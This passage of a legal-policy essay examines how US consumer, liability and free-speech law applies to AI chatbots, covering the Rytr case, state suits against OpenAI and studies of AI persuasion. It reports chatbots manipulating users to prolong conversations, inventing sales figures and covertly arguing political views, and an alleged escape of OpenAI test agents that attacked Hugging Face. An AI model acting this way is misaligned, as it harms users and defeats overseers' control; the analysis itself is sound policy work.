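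The abusive standard doesn't apply to AI companions, because companionship isn't a financial product. If a state extended the standard to all consumer services, a case would depend on whether the user could reasonably trust the app. Replika's maker, for example, advertises it as "the AI companion who cares". Someone who has confided in it every night for a year might reasonably rely on it not to exploit their affection. That argument would be much weaker for someone who had just downloaded the app.

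Under the AI Act, the technique could well count as manipulative, and it changes what people do. But the user knows they want to leave and can see how to, so it isn't obvious that the chatbot has appreciably impaired their ability to make an informed decision. Eight hours a year is also unlikely to count as significant harm.

Greater harm would change the result under all of these standards. For example, the chatbot might keep a depressed teenager awake until three every morning, or charge $5 to reveal the "one more thing". The FTC could plausibly allege unfairness in both cases, because loss of sleep is a health risk and $5 from each of a million users is substantial injury. Under the AI Act's preamble, harm can accumulate over time when a system exploits vulnerable people, which would help a case about the teenager.

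### Defining manipulation

A law against manipulation as such would need to define it, and philosophers don't agree on a definition. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, quoted by El-Sayed and colleagues, define it as influencing someone's decisions "intentionally and covertly" by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Their definition explains what was wrong with how the chatbot sold the widower a course, because he would probably have resisted if he had understood why it mentioned his wife.

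Requiring manipulation to be intentional and covert causes problems for AI. A chatbot that learned from data how to answer goodbyes may not intend to manipulate anyone, and its maker may never have noticed those answers. Some of this behavior is also open. Participants in the experiments rated a chatbot as manipulative when it said "No, you're not going." El-Sayed and colleagues note that the philosopher Michael Klenk rejects the covertness requirement for this kind of reason.

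A definition of manipulation that doesn't require intention fits AI better but is very broad. *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* (Cheong, 2024) defines AI manipulation as subtle influence on people's thoughts or behavior without their full awareness, whether or not anyone intended it. Few people are fully aware of what influences them, so a chatbot that explains a tax rule in a warm tone would arguably qualify. A legal ban would therefore need a further condition, such as harm or a conflict of interest.

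The law professor Cass Sunstein instead calls an influence manipulative if it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberate choice. An influence can meet this definition without secrecy or a false belief, and the "one more thing" reply fits it quite well. But depending on how "sufficiently" is read, graphic health warnings on cigarette packets might also count as manipulative. Sunstein thinks the law seldom polices manipulation largely because it comes in too many degrees to ban outright. In his view, the case for legal action grows stronger as the manipulator becomes more self-interested and more successful at bypassing people's judgement. Both factors strengthen the case against a company that trains a model to increase time spent and keeps whatever works.

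The other difficulty is deciding what counts as harm. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish between harm from the outcome of persuasion, such as a bad purchase, and harm from the process, which damages a person's ability to decide for themselves. Many philosophers think that manipulation wrongs people even when it turns out well for them. US consumer law mostly requires a bad outcome. There is a practical case for this, because lost money is easy to count, and a regulator who could punish any interference with people's autonomy would have enormous discretion over advertising, charity appeals and fitness apps. But it means the law does nothing about a tactic that takes a little time from everyone.

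A more modest approach would follow ROSCA, which never mentions manipulation. It requires specific conduct from sellers at a moment when they are tempted to exploit people. A similar rule for companion apps could prohibit chatbots from trying to prolong a conversation after a user clearly says goodbye. A regulator could check compliance by sending a few hundred goodbyes and reading the replies, much as De Freitas and colleagues did. The rule would need exceptions, for example to let a chatbot respond when someone hints at suicide as they leave, or to let users ask for a coach that argues with them.

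Such a rule would still miss many cases. De Freitas and colleagues found that users said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of conversations in records from three chatbots, including Flourish. Most people simply stop typing, and a model trained to increase time spent could learn to start persuading them to stay a few messages earlier.

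## Who answers for what the system says

A rule about how companion apps handle goodbyes must specify who has to obey it. An app may run on a model that another company trained, and it may carry offers from advertisers. Marketing law has dealt with similar arrangements for a century, because the person who makes a false claim to a customer often works for, or is supplied by, someone else.

### The seller and the people around it

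The seller is the easiest to hold responsible. Under Section 5, a company is liable for false claims its employees and sales agents make as part of their jobs, even if it told them to be honest. In *FTC v. Stefanchik* (2009), a federal appeals court held the seller of a money-making course liable for what an outside telemarketing firm had told customers.

After its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about refunds on bereavement fares, Air Canada argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. American courts don't have to follow that decision, but they would probably reach the same result. A chatbot isn't an agent in the usual legal sense because it can't agree to act for anyone, but a court can treat its words as the company's own.

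Many direct-response sellers also use affiliates, independent marketers who earn a commission on each sale. The rule on sellers' liability for affiliates is more lenient. According to *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), a company is liable for its affiliates' deception only if it actually knows about the deception and either takes part in it or has the power to stop it and doesn't. A seller's liability therefore depends heavily on how closely it directs its marketers, since a marketer who follows the seller's script starts to look like an agent.

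Owners and executives can be personally liable too. According to Ferguson, the FTC must show that the person had some knowledge of the practice and either took part in it or had the authority to control it.

Courts can also treat several companies as a common enterprise if they share things like owners, staff, offices and bank accounts. Each company is then liable for the others' deception, so an owner can't escape liability by putting the sales operation in a company with no money. The FTC would need evidence of how the companies operated together, but it wouldn't have to show that each of them had made the false statements, the point on which the SEC's case against Agora failed.

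The last group is suppliers. In *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery Co.* (1922), a manufacturer had falsely labeled its clothing as wool. It argued that it had deceived nobody, because the shops that bought the clothing knew the labels were false. The Supreme Court held it responsible anyway, because it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers. Lawyers now call this "means and instrumentalities" liability.

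### Four positions in an AI chain

These rules fit an AI system's developer, the company that deploys it, an advertiser and a user roughly as follows.

| Party | What it does | Likely basis of liability | Must the FTC prove knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model and licenses it to others | Supplier | Usually |
| Deployer | Gives the chatbot its instructions and puts it in front of customers | Seller | No |
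| Advertiser | Pays the deployer to promote its product | Principal if it directs the pitch, otherwise the affiliate rule | Only under the affiliate rule |
| User | Asks a model for sales copy and publishes it | Seller | No |

One company can hold two of these positions. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and also offers ChatGPT to the public, so a regulator who objects to ChatGPT's answers doesn't need a theory of supplier liability to act against OpenAI.

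### An invented trading record

Suppose a publisher sells an options newsletter for $1,500 a year through a chatbot that runs on a model licensed from a developer. A visitor asks how the newsletter's past recommendations have done. The chatbot replies that they gained 38% a year from 2019 to 2024. The visitor subscribes, but the newsletter started in 2025 and has no record for those years.

The publisher has violated Section 5, even though nobody there wrote the claim. A sister company that shares the publisher's staff and bank account could be liable as part of a common enterprise.

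The publisher's owner isn't personally liable at first, because she doesn't know about the claim. By March she does, because customer service has forwarded her a dozen complaints about the same figure. She also has control over the chatbot, and she leaves it running because sales are up.

A developer that licenses a general-purpose model to thousands of businesses, and has never heard of the one at issue, is harder to hold liable than one that sells a ready-made sales agent for newsletters. Suppose that such an agent invents a trading record in one conversation out of 500, and that 300 publishers each have 1,000 conversations a month. Each publisher would have about two false records a month and might never notice them. The developer would have about 600 in its logs and could prevent most of them with one update. Supplier liability would be most useful in this case, because only the developer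 can easily see the pattern.

Suppose a brokerage pays the publisher $200 for every account the chatbot persuades someone to open, and the chatbot invents a track record for the brokerage's trading service. The publisher is still responsible for its chatbot. The brokerage is probably responsible as well if it wrote the chatbot's instructions. If it only pays the commission, the FTC would need evidence that the brokerage knew about the false claims and could have stopped them. A weakness of this rule is that a brokerage that pays for results and never asks how the chatbot gets them has a fairly good defense.

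In the last version, a freelance copywriter asks a general-purpose assistant for a sales letter. He mentions no results, but the draft includes the 38% figure, and the publisher mails the letter. The publisher is liable, just as it would be if the copywriter had made up the figure. The copywriter could be liable too if he knew the figure was false. Whether the assistant's developer is also liable is close to the question the FTC faced in its case against Rytr.

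### The Rytr case

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with 43 uses, from emails to story plots. In April 2021 it introduced one for writing testimonials and reviews. Unlimited text cost $29 a month, and the company earned $3.8 million in the year to May 2023.

The FTC's complaint against Rytr (2024) gives examples of the tool's output. A user who typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo" got a review written as if by a delighted dog owner whose pet was shedding less and had a shinier coat. Another user asked for a review of "this roofing company near me" and got one that began "I am a roofer by trade" and described two years as a customer.

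Twenty-four subscribers each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One generated over 83,000 for packing and moving services. Another generated over 39,200 in December 2022 alone, about 1,260 a day, for "replica" designer handbags and watches. A third subscriber, who had signed up with a business email address, generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name.

The FTC alleged that Rytr had supplied the means to deceive consumers, and that offering the tool was an unfair practice because it was likely to flood the market with fake reviews. The majority thought the tool's likely only use was to help subscribers post fake reviews. Truth in Advertising (2024) supported the case, stressing that users didn't have to enter anything about their experience with a product.

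Two of the five commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. Ferguson pointed out that the FTC had not identified any published review that came from the tool. He also thought the tool had an obvious honest use, since someone who had really bought the shampoo could correct the draft. If a possible dishonest use were enough to make a product illegal, he argued, pencils, paper and word processors would be illegal too. He compared the case with *Sony v. Universal* (1984), in which the Supreme Court refused to hold the maker of a video recorder liable for its customers' copyright infringement because the machine also had substantial lawful uses.

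Holyoak described Rytr as a neutral service that users might have misused, according to MediaPost's *AI Company Rytr Enabled Users To Create Fake Reviews, FTC Charges*. She also said the settlement went too far by banning every kind of review service.

The dissenters were right that an honest reviewer could use the tool, which makes a complete ban hard to defend. But the comparison with pencils is too generous. Unlike a pencil, the tool can add details of its own, such as that the writer is a roofer, and no honest customer needs 39,200 reviews of replica handbags in a month. The FTC would have had a stronger case if it had concentrated on accounts generating reviews at that volume, found some of the reviews online, and asked whether Rytr had noticed what its heaviest users were doing.

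Rytr settled. The final order of December 16, 2024, which the FTC approved 3 to 2, barred the company from selling any service dedicated to or promoted for writing reviews or testimonials.

The Rytr order lasted about a year. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Ferguson had become chairman by then. On December 22, 2025, the FTC canceled the order, as Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reports. Rytr agreed to the cancellation, so nobody argued for keeping the order.

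The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* gives legal reasons as well as political ones. The agency concluded that its own complaint had never described a violation. The unfairness charge failed because the complaint contained no facts showing that the tool was likely to cause substantial injury, or that any harm outweighed the benefits of a quick way to write reviews. On the other charge, the FTC listed three situations in which courts and the agency have held suppliers liable:

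- the supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers
- the product or service is inherently deceptive
- the supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to violate Section 5.

It found that Rytr fitted none of them.

### What is left of supplier liability

Hardly any AI tool is inherently deceptive in this sense. The classic examples of inherently deceptive products are punch boards, which manufacturers made specifically for shops to run illegal lotteries. A general-purpose model has many honest uses, and even the maker of a narrow tool can usually point to one, as Rytr could with its editable first drafts.

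It is less clear when an AI company has supplied deceptive marketing material. The FTC said that Rytr had not "itself created deceptive marketing material", although Rytr's software had written every word of the dog shampoo review. The FTC evidently regards the user as the author. That is reasonable for a review, because "I am a roofer by trade" becomes false only when someone who isn't a roofer posts it. It is less convincing for the invented trading record, because the claim that the newsletter gained 38% a year is false whoever publishes it, and the copywriter who received the draft hadn't asked for a false number. A developer whose product regularly put such figures into sales letters would have more trouble arguing that it only supplies a writing tool.

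Knowledge is the most promising basis for future cases. In *Waltham Watch Co. v. FTC* (1963), a clockmaker that licensed its famous name to another company was liable because it knew the licensee was using the name to pass off other clocks as the clockmaker's, and did nothing. An AI developer is in much the same position if it reads its logs, finds a customer using its sales agent to invent trading records, and keeps serving that customer.

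How much the supplier must know is a little uncertain. Ferguson accepts in one part of his dissent that "reason to know" is enough, but near the end he argues that the government must at least show that the supplier knew. The FTC used the broader wording when it canceled the order. The difference matters for AI because requiring actual knowledge would give developers a reason not to look at their logs. "Reason to know" would cover a developer that ignored a stream of complaints, but perhaps not one that received no complaints.

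The 2025 decision is the FTC's reading of its own statute, not a court ruling, and a later commission could return to the earlier view. By a Frankfurt Kurnit lawyer's count, the FTC reopened more orders in 2025 than in any previous year, so companies can't rely much on its current position. In 2026, several states also used their own consumer protection laws against the largest AI developer.

### The state suits against OpenAI

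On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). They sued separately so that each could use its own consumer fraud act, according to Opsahl (*Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, 2026). Florida had sued in June, Texas followed later in October, and California filed a rather different case in November.

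The suits challenge both OpenAI's statements about its product and the product's output to users. Only the claims about output test whether marketing law extends to AI systems.

According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, the core allegation in all eight October suits is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe when it wasn't. The states say the company led people to believe it tested ChatGPT adequately while putting profit ahead of safety.

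California's case is also relevant, although it concerns OpenAI's experiments rather than ChatGPT. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments and monitored them closely. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents escaped such an environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. The state says OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face and has since admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

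These allegations may be very serious, but the legal question is familiar. People at a company made claims about its product or safeguards, and the state says those claims were misleading. A court can decide whether they were as it would in a case about a mouthwash label, without considering who is responsible for generated text.

Iowa alleges that ChatGPT has given users false medical advice and encouraged violence and self-harm. Its petition cites a lawsuit by the parents of a teenager who died after taking a combination of drugs that, they say, the chatbot told him was safe. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information with it and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. According to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users'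 trust, and then abused that trust.

Florida alleges that OpenAI built ChatGPT to act as a "friend, ally, collaborator, or even romantic partner" so that people would use it more and keep paying, Shanley reports in *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*. If the state can prove that, ChatGPT would be the same kind of optimized AI system as those that learned to prolong goodbyes.

The claim about the drugs comes closest to ordinary deception. "This combination is safe" is an express statement about health, and the boy's parents say he relied on it. But consumer protection laws mostly deal with statements that help sell something, and ChatGPT wasn't selling drugs. The states can argue that the answer was part of a service OpenAI sells. OpenAI could respond that a wrong answer is a defect in the service, which falls under product liability law. Florida has prepared for this by adding claims for negligence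 and strict liability, according to PPC Land. The conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly discouraged teenagers from talking to their parents may contain no false statement, so they fit better under the states' bans on unfair practices.

OpenAI says that no system can be perfect and it has built protections for young users. In August 2026 it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, and the Associated Press notes that all the incidents in the October suits may have happened before then. The states doubt that the new version is much safer.

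These cases may still leave open who is responsible for what a chatbot says. A dangerous answer is also evidence that "safe" was a misleading description, so a court could rule for the states on OpenAI's marketing alone. The parties could also settle, as Meta and nearly every state did in August 2026 for $18 billion. When the Iowa Attorney General's office asked to hire outside lawyers for its case, it said no court had yet decided such claims.

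Florida and Texas are also suing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Florida's complaint names five OpenAI companies. Under the federal rule, a regulator would have to show what Altman knew and what he could control. His authority over the company's public statements should be fairly easy to prove, but it would be harder to show that he knew how ChatGPT was answering particular kinds of question, unless he had received internal reports about it.

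### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability as publishers of information that someone else provided. It is the main reason people usually can't sue a shopping site over a customer's false review. It doesn't protect a company that is responsible, even in part, for creating the information.

The protection does not apply to what OpenAI said about its own safety testing, but it could apply to what ChatGPT told users. An AI company might argue that its model only rearranges text that other people wrote, or that the user's request produced the answer. These arguments look weak for the invented trading record, because only the chatbot's makers and operator had a part in creating it.

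An earlier marketing case, *FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016), supports the same conclusion. A federal appeals court denied Section 230 protection to LeadClick, which ran an affiliate network, because it had helped develop its affiliates' fake news sites. A company that trains a model to write sales pitches is at least as closely involved in what the model writes as LeadClick was in those sites.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) produced one of the first rulings on harm from a chatbot's words. A mother sued over the death of her teenage son, who had used the company's chatbots, and a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The company hadn't relied on Section 230 in asking for dismissal, so the ruling did not resolve whether that law protects companies from liability for what their chatbots say.

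The defense is stronger when the false information comes from someone else. If an assistant answers a shopper's question about a blender by accurately quoting a false warranty claim from the seller's page, the seller provided that claim. But if the assistant adds that most owners love the blender, and nothing on the page supports this, the company that runs the assistant would have to defend that statement as its own.

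## Free speech and persuasion that sells nothing

Congress can change Section 230, which is a statute, but the First Amendment limits what Congress, the states and the FTC may punish. The First Amendment didn't help Stansberry, who charged $1,000 for a tip, because it doesn't protect fraud. But AI systems also talk to people about politics, health and their families without selling anything. A company sued over those conversations has a much better free speech defense than he had.

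### Why the newsletter cases survive

Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content. The government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws pass. Cases against deceptive sellers can avoid this test on any of three grounds.

The Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) lists fraud, along with defamation and "fighting words," among the few kinds of speech that governments have traditionally been free to punish. In 2003 the Court let Illinois sue fundraisers who kept 85% of the donations after telling donors that much of their money would go to veterans. But the state had to show by clear and convincing evidence that the fundraisers knew their statements were false and meant to mislead donors. The Court thought that requiring such strong proof left enough room for honest speech.

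The second ground covers commercial speech, which proposes a transaction. In *Central Hudson* (1980), a case about a ban on advertising by an electric utility, the Supreme Court held that the government may prohibit commercial speech that is misleading or promotes something illegal. To restrict other commercial speech, the government needs a substantial interest, and the restriction must directly advance that interest without going further than necessary. The government does not have to prove that the speaker knew the speech was misleading, so the FTC can act against an honest mistake in a brochure.

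The government may also require sellers to disclose facts. In *Zauderer* (1985), an Ohio lawyer advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but didn't mention that they would still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed the state to require him to disclose this. Such a requirement must cover only "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, be reasonably related to preventing deception, and not be unduly burdensome. A disclosure such as "Hotels pay us to rank them higher" would easily meet that standard.

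### When nothing is for sale

A chatbot could tell one user that a basic income would bankrupt the state by 2030, and another that the moon landings were staged. It could tell a third, who is lonely, "Your sister doesn't understand you the way I do." It would be promoting a political view, a conspiracy theory and loyalty to itself without asking anyone to buy anything.

The first two statements propose no transaction, so the government can't ban them just for being misleading or false. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely claimed at a meeting to hold the Medal of Honor, a lie Congress had made a crime. The government argued that the laws against fraud and defamation implied a general power to restrict false statements. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that the statute violated the First Amendment. The leading opinion distinguished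 lies told to obtain money or a job, but Alvarez had gained nothing of the kind.

If a chatbot invents a statistic about basic income, the false statement is closer to the one in Alvarez than to the one in Stansberry, because the chatbot isn't selling anything. Fraud law would apply if the chatbot used the statistic to raise donations, but the state would have to prove that somebody knew it was false, and that element is the one most likely to be missing when a model writes the words. Section 5 doesn't require proof of intent, so sales claims don't raise this problem. The Constitution allows this largely because sales pitches are commercial speech.

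The leading opinion in *Alvarez* also relied on public correction. After the lie became public, the press reported it and a fellow board member called for Alvarez's resignation. Only one person sees a false claim in a private chat, so critics may never get the chance to answer it. This is a good reason to worry about chatbots, but the Court hasn't made an exception for lies told in private.

The remark about the sister is harder to classify because a companion app earns money when people stay attached to it. In *Bolger* (1983), the Supreme Court treated informational pamphlets about condoms as commercial speech because they were advertisements, referred to a product and had an economic motive. The Court said no single feature was enough. The chatbot's remark refers to the product and has a profit motive behind it, but it doesn't look much like an ad. Newspaper editorials also keep subscribers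 loyal, yet they aren't treated as commercial speech. The remark about the sister probably isn't a sales pitch, unlike "If you cancel, you'll lose me forever," which is a pitch for another month's subscription.

Courts can uphold disclosure rules outside commerce, but they examine them more closely. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court let corporations spend freely on independent election ads but upheld rules that make them say who paid. A similar rule for a chatbot that a campaign pays to promote a candidate would have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge. A rule that made the owner explain the chatbot's general outlook on politics would be harder to defend.

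### Advice between two people

A state might try to treat personal conversations with a chatbot as a service, like therapy, and regulate them more strictly than books or speeches. *Chiles* makes this difficult. Kaley Chiles is a licensed counselor in Colorado who uses only talk therapy. A 2019 state law barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to support a minor who was exploring their identity or undergoing a gender transition. The lower courts saw the law as a rule about professional conduct that affected speech only incidentally.

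The Supreme Court disagreed by eight votes to one. It held that her talk therapy was speech even if the state called it treatment, and that the law discriminated by letting her express one view but not the other. It also repeated that "professional speech" is not a separate category with weaker protection. The decision concerns only how the law applies to talk therapy and leaves the ban on physical methods in place. The Court sent the case back for a stricter review instead of striking down the law.

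A state therefore can't avoid the First Amendment by calling an AI system's personal advice a service. The duties of investment advisers still look fairly secure. A rule that an adviser must disclose a commission requires the adviser to state a fact, but doesn't restrict which shares the adviser may praise.

Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law based on content but neutral between viewpoints would raise "a different and more difficult question". She reasoned that courts can be less wary when there is no realistic risk that the government is suppressing ideas. That reasoning would help defend a rule against chatbots prolonging a conversation after the user says goodbye. A regulator would have to read the chatbot's reply to apply the rule, so the rule depends on content, but it doesn't favor any opinion. A law that banned chatbots from criticizing a user's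 parents but let them praise the parents would be much more vulnerable to challenge.

The majority pointed to malpractice suits, which require proof that a breach of duty caused an injury, as a traditional way of dealing with bad professional advice. A critic writing for SCOTUSblog asked whether a state could still forbid therapists to advise patients to commit suicide. It probably could, but it would have to show that the law survives strict scrutiny. In her dissent, Justice Jackson objected that Chiles was "not speaking in the ether" but providing health care under a state license. Few AI systems hold a license, so the companies that run them have no reason to expect more regulation on that basis than Chiles faced.

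Consent is an important difference. Chiles said that she helped clients pursue goals they had chosen, and the Court stressed that they consented. Someone whose chatbot has secret instructions to change their mind hasn't consented to that persuasion.

### Whose speech is it?

These protections matter to an AI company only if the output counts as speech that somebody has a right to make or hear. The closest Supreme Court decision is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms could remove or rank posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but a majority said that selecting and arranging other people's posts is expression, and that the government can't "un-bias" it.

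Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), three digital rights groups, apply this reasoning to AI. In their view, developers make expressive choices when they decide what text to train a model on, which answers to reward and what instructions to give it. They add that video games have full protection even though what appears on screen depends on the player.

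*Moody* doesn't go that far. The majority did not address feeds that respond only to users' behavior and apply no standards of the platform's own. Justice Barrett also questioned whether a person with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide what to remove.

In *Garcia*, the suit over the death of a teenager who had used Character Technologies' chatbots, the company asked the court to dismiss the case on free speech grounds and compared its chatbots to characters in video games. Judge Anne Conway rejected the request on May 21, 2025. She wrote that the company hadn't explained "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech", as quoted by Courthouse News.

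The headline of Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) makes the ruling sound more final than it was, because the judge said only that she wasn't prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech "at this stage". According to the Free Speech Center, she also found that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbots' words. The parties settled in January 2026 without a final ruling on whether the output is speech.

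The arguments on both sides will return. TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, argued that a model's output has no human intention behind it and that work without a human author is already excluded from copyright. Garcia's lawyers cited an earlier case in which a federal appeals court doubted that Blackie, a talking cat, had free speech rights. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, the company called the comparison misplaced. The free speech group FIRE objected in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that the judge had overlooked other people whose rights were at stake.

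FIRE has a point that a chatbot, like a printing press, doesn't need rights of its own if the developer is speaking through it or the user has a right to listen. But the developer's claim depends on whether it chose the message. A company that instructs its chatbot to argue against a basic income has chosen the message and can claim the words as its own. If the company trains the chatbot only to hold people's attention, and the chatbot learns to agree with whatever each user already believes, nobody has chosen a message. Political steering may therefore have more protection when it is deliberate than when it is accidental, which is awkward for anyone mainly worried about deliberate steering.

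A company that tells one court that its chatbot's answers are its own expression will have trouble persuading another court that somebody else provided them, as a Section 230 defense requires.

### The case against the FTC's proposal

Public Knowledge and the other groups asked the FTC to withdraw its July 2026 proposal on hidden objectives in AI systems. They compare it to a hypothetical policy in which an agency announces that readers expect the truth from newspapers, and that any paper that puts ideology ahead of accuracy must change how it edits or print a prominent disclaimer. Hardly anyone would accept such a policy as consumer protection.

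The groups also think the proposal is biased against one set of political views. The executive order behind it builds on an earlier order that lists ideas the administration dislikes, such as critical race theory and systemic racism. A future FTC could use the same power against what a model says about vaccines or climate change, and the groups would object to that too.

The statement may violate the First Amendment even if it is non-binding. In a 1963 case, a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books but warned distributors about titles it considered unsuitable for young people, and the Supreme Court treated the warnings as censorship. The disclaimer raises a further problem because *Zauderer* covers only uncontroversial facts, and this disclaimer would make a company confess that it put ideology ahead of accuracy.

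The best reply starts from Sayyed's point that deception is a mismatch between what a company says about its product and what the product does. Finding such a mismatch doesn't require deciding which political answer is correct. The groups accept that the FTC can sue a company for overstating the accuracy of its AI detection tool. Their newspaper comparison also supports this reply, because a paper may review restaurants according to any taste or politics it likes, but the FTC has long regarded ads disguised as news articles as deceptive. A company can tell users that a hotel pays it a commission without describing its beliefs.

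This reply supports Sayyed's neutral version of the rule, limited to factual disclosures. Sayyed himself has constitutional doubts about the FTC's draft. The groups propose alternatives, including a requirement that companies publish the standing instructions they give their chatbots. Those instructions already exist, so publishing them wouldn't force a company to take a position. In a 2026 study the groups cite, 89% of participants wanted at least some openness of this kind.

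Publishing a chatbot's instructions would show whether it was told to favor certain hotels, but not whether it learned to favor them in training, because nobody would have written that preference down. A rule could also require a company to state which user response it trained the system to increase, such as bookings or time spent. That would be a fact about the product, although a statement like "we trained it to be fair" would reopen the argument about values.

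### How well AI persuades when it isn't selling

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader. In the first three of its four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told whether they were talking to a person or a machine. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

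The human debaters, who included four world champions, were given help and incentives to perform well. They chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research, and top performers could win £1,000. Some came back for coaching that let them practice against the AI and see how it would have responded in their place.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
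|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and only tied with the coached debaters.

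Those claims had about the same association with persuasion whether they were accurate or inaccurate, and people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. This is the most troubling finding for the law, because *Alvarez* rests on the assumption that listeners can usually recognize the truth once somebody offers it.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

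Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Other research also finds AI persuasive in conversations that researchers set up. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found the models more persuasive than standard campaign ads. Labels may not help much. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which telling people that AI had written a message made it no less persuasive.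 That label identified only the author, though, and did not disclose a sponsor or a hidden aim.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

All of these studies paid people to read political messages or take part in conversations that researchers had designed to persuade them. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot with web search and a phone app and recruited registered voters from three states. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of the chatbot.

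One version had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot for the next eight weeks. As part of the final survey, some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

The covert version moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as if it were a vote. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion on it by 1 percentage point, and one open conversation by 21. The 1-point result could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7, but the 0.034 effect on the full set of questions was narrowly statistically significant.

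The covert chatbot had less effect than the open conversation partly because it rarely raised basic income. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it come up, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. A passing remark also seems to be much weaker than a sustained argument, since the estimated effect on people who did encounter the argument was still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

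Users rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased than the unmodified one and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder might persuade more people but would risk losing customers.

### What this means for rules

The open conversations provide little support for a ban on AI political persuasion. A chatbot that changes someone's mind about a policy through open argument is doing what the First Amendment most clearly protects. A ban on changing people's beliefs would also stop useful conversations, such as those in nine trials cited by Velez and colleagues, where talking with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations.

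The covert result should make people less afraid that one hidden instruction could swing an election. It doesn't prove safety, because Velez and colleagues tested a restrained instruction on one issue and didn't train the model to persuade or feed it biased sources. Small effects can also matter in a close vote. If a quarter of voters used a chatbot that moved 1% of those users from "no" to "yes" on a ballot measure, the margin would change by half a percentage point (0.25 × 1 × 2).

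Selling is different because the customer has already raised the subject. People asked Salvi and colleagues' chatbots for a book, so the chatbots could promote sponsored titles in every conversation. The evidence for regulating hidden persuasion is therefore stronger in shopping, where the Constitution also allows more regulation.

For political persuasion, independent audits are more promising than bans. Covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot says, so an auditor can ask it the same questions every month and look for changes. If the company advertises that its chatbot has no political agenda and an auditor finds an instruction to argue against a basic income, the FTC can challenge the advertisement without having to decide whether a basic income is a good idea.

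## Proof, penalties and repeat offending

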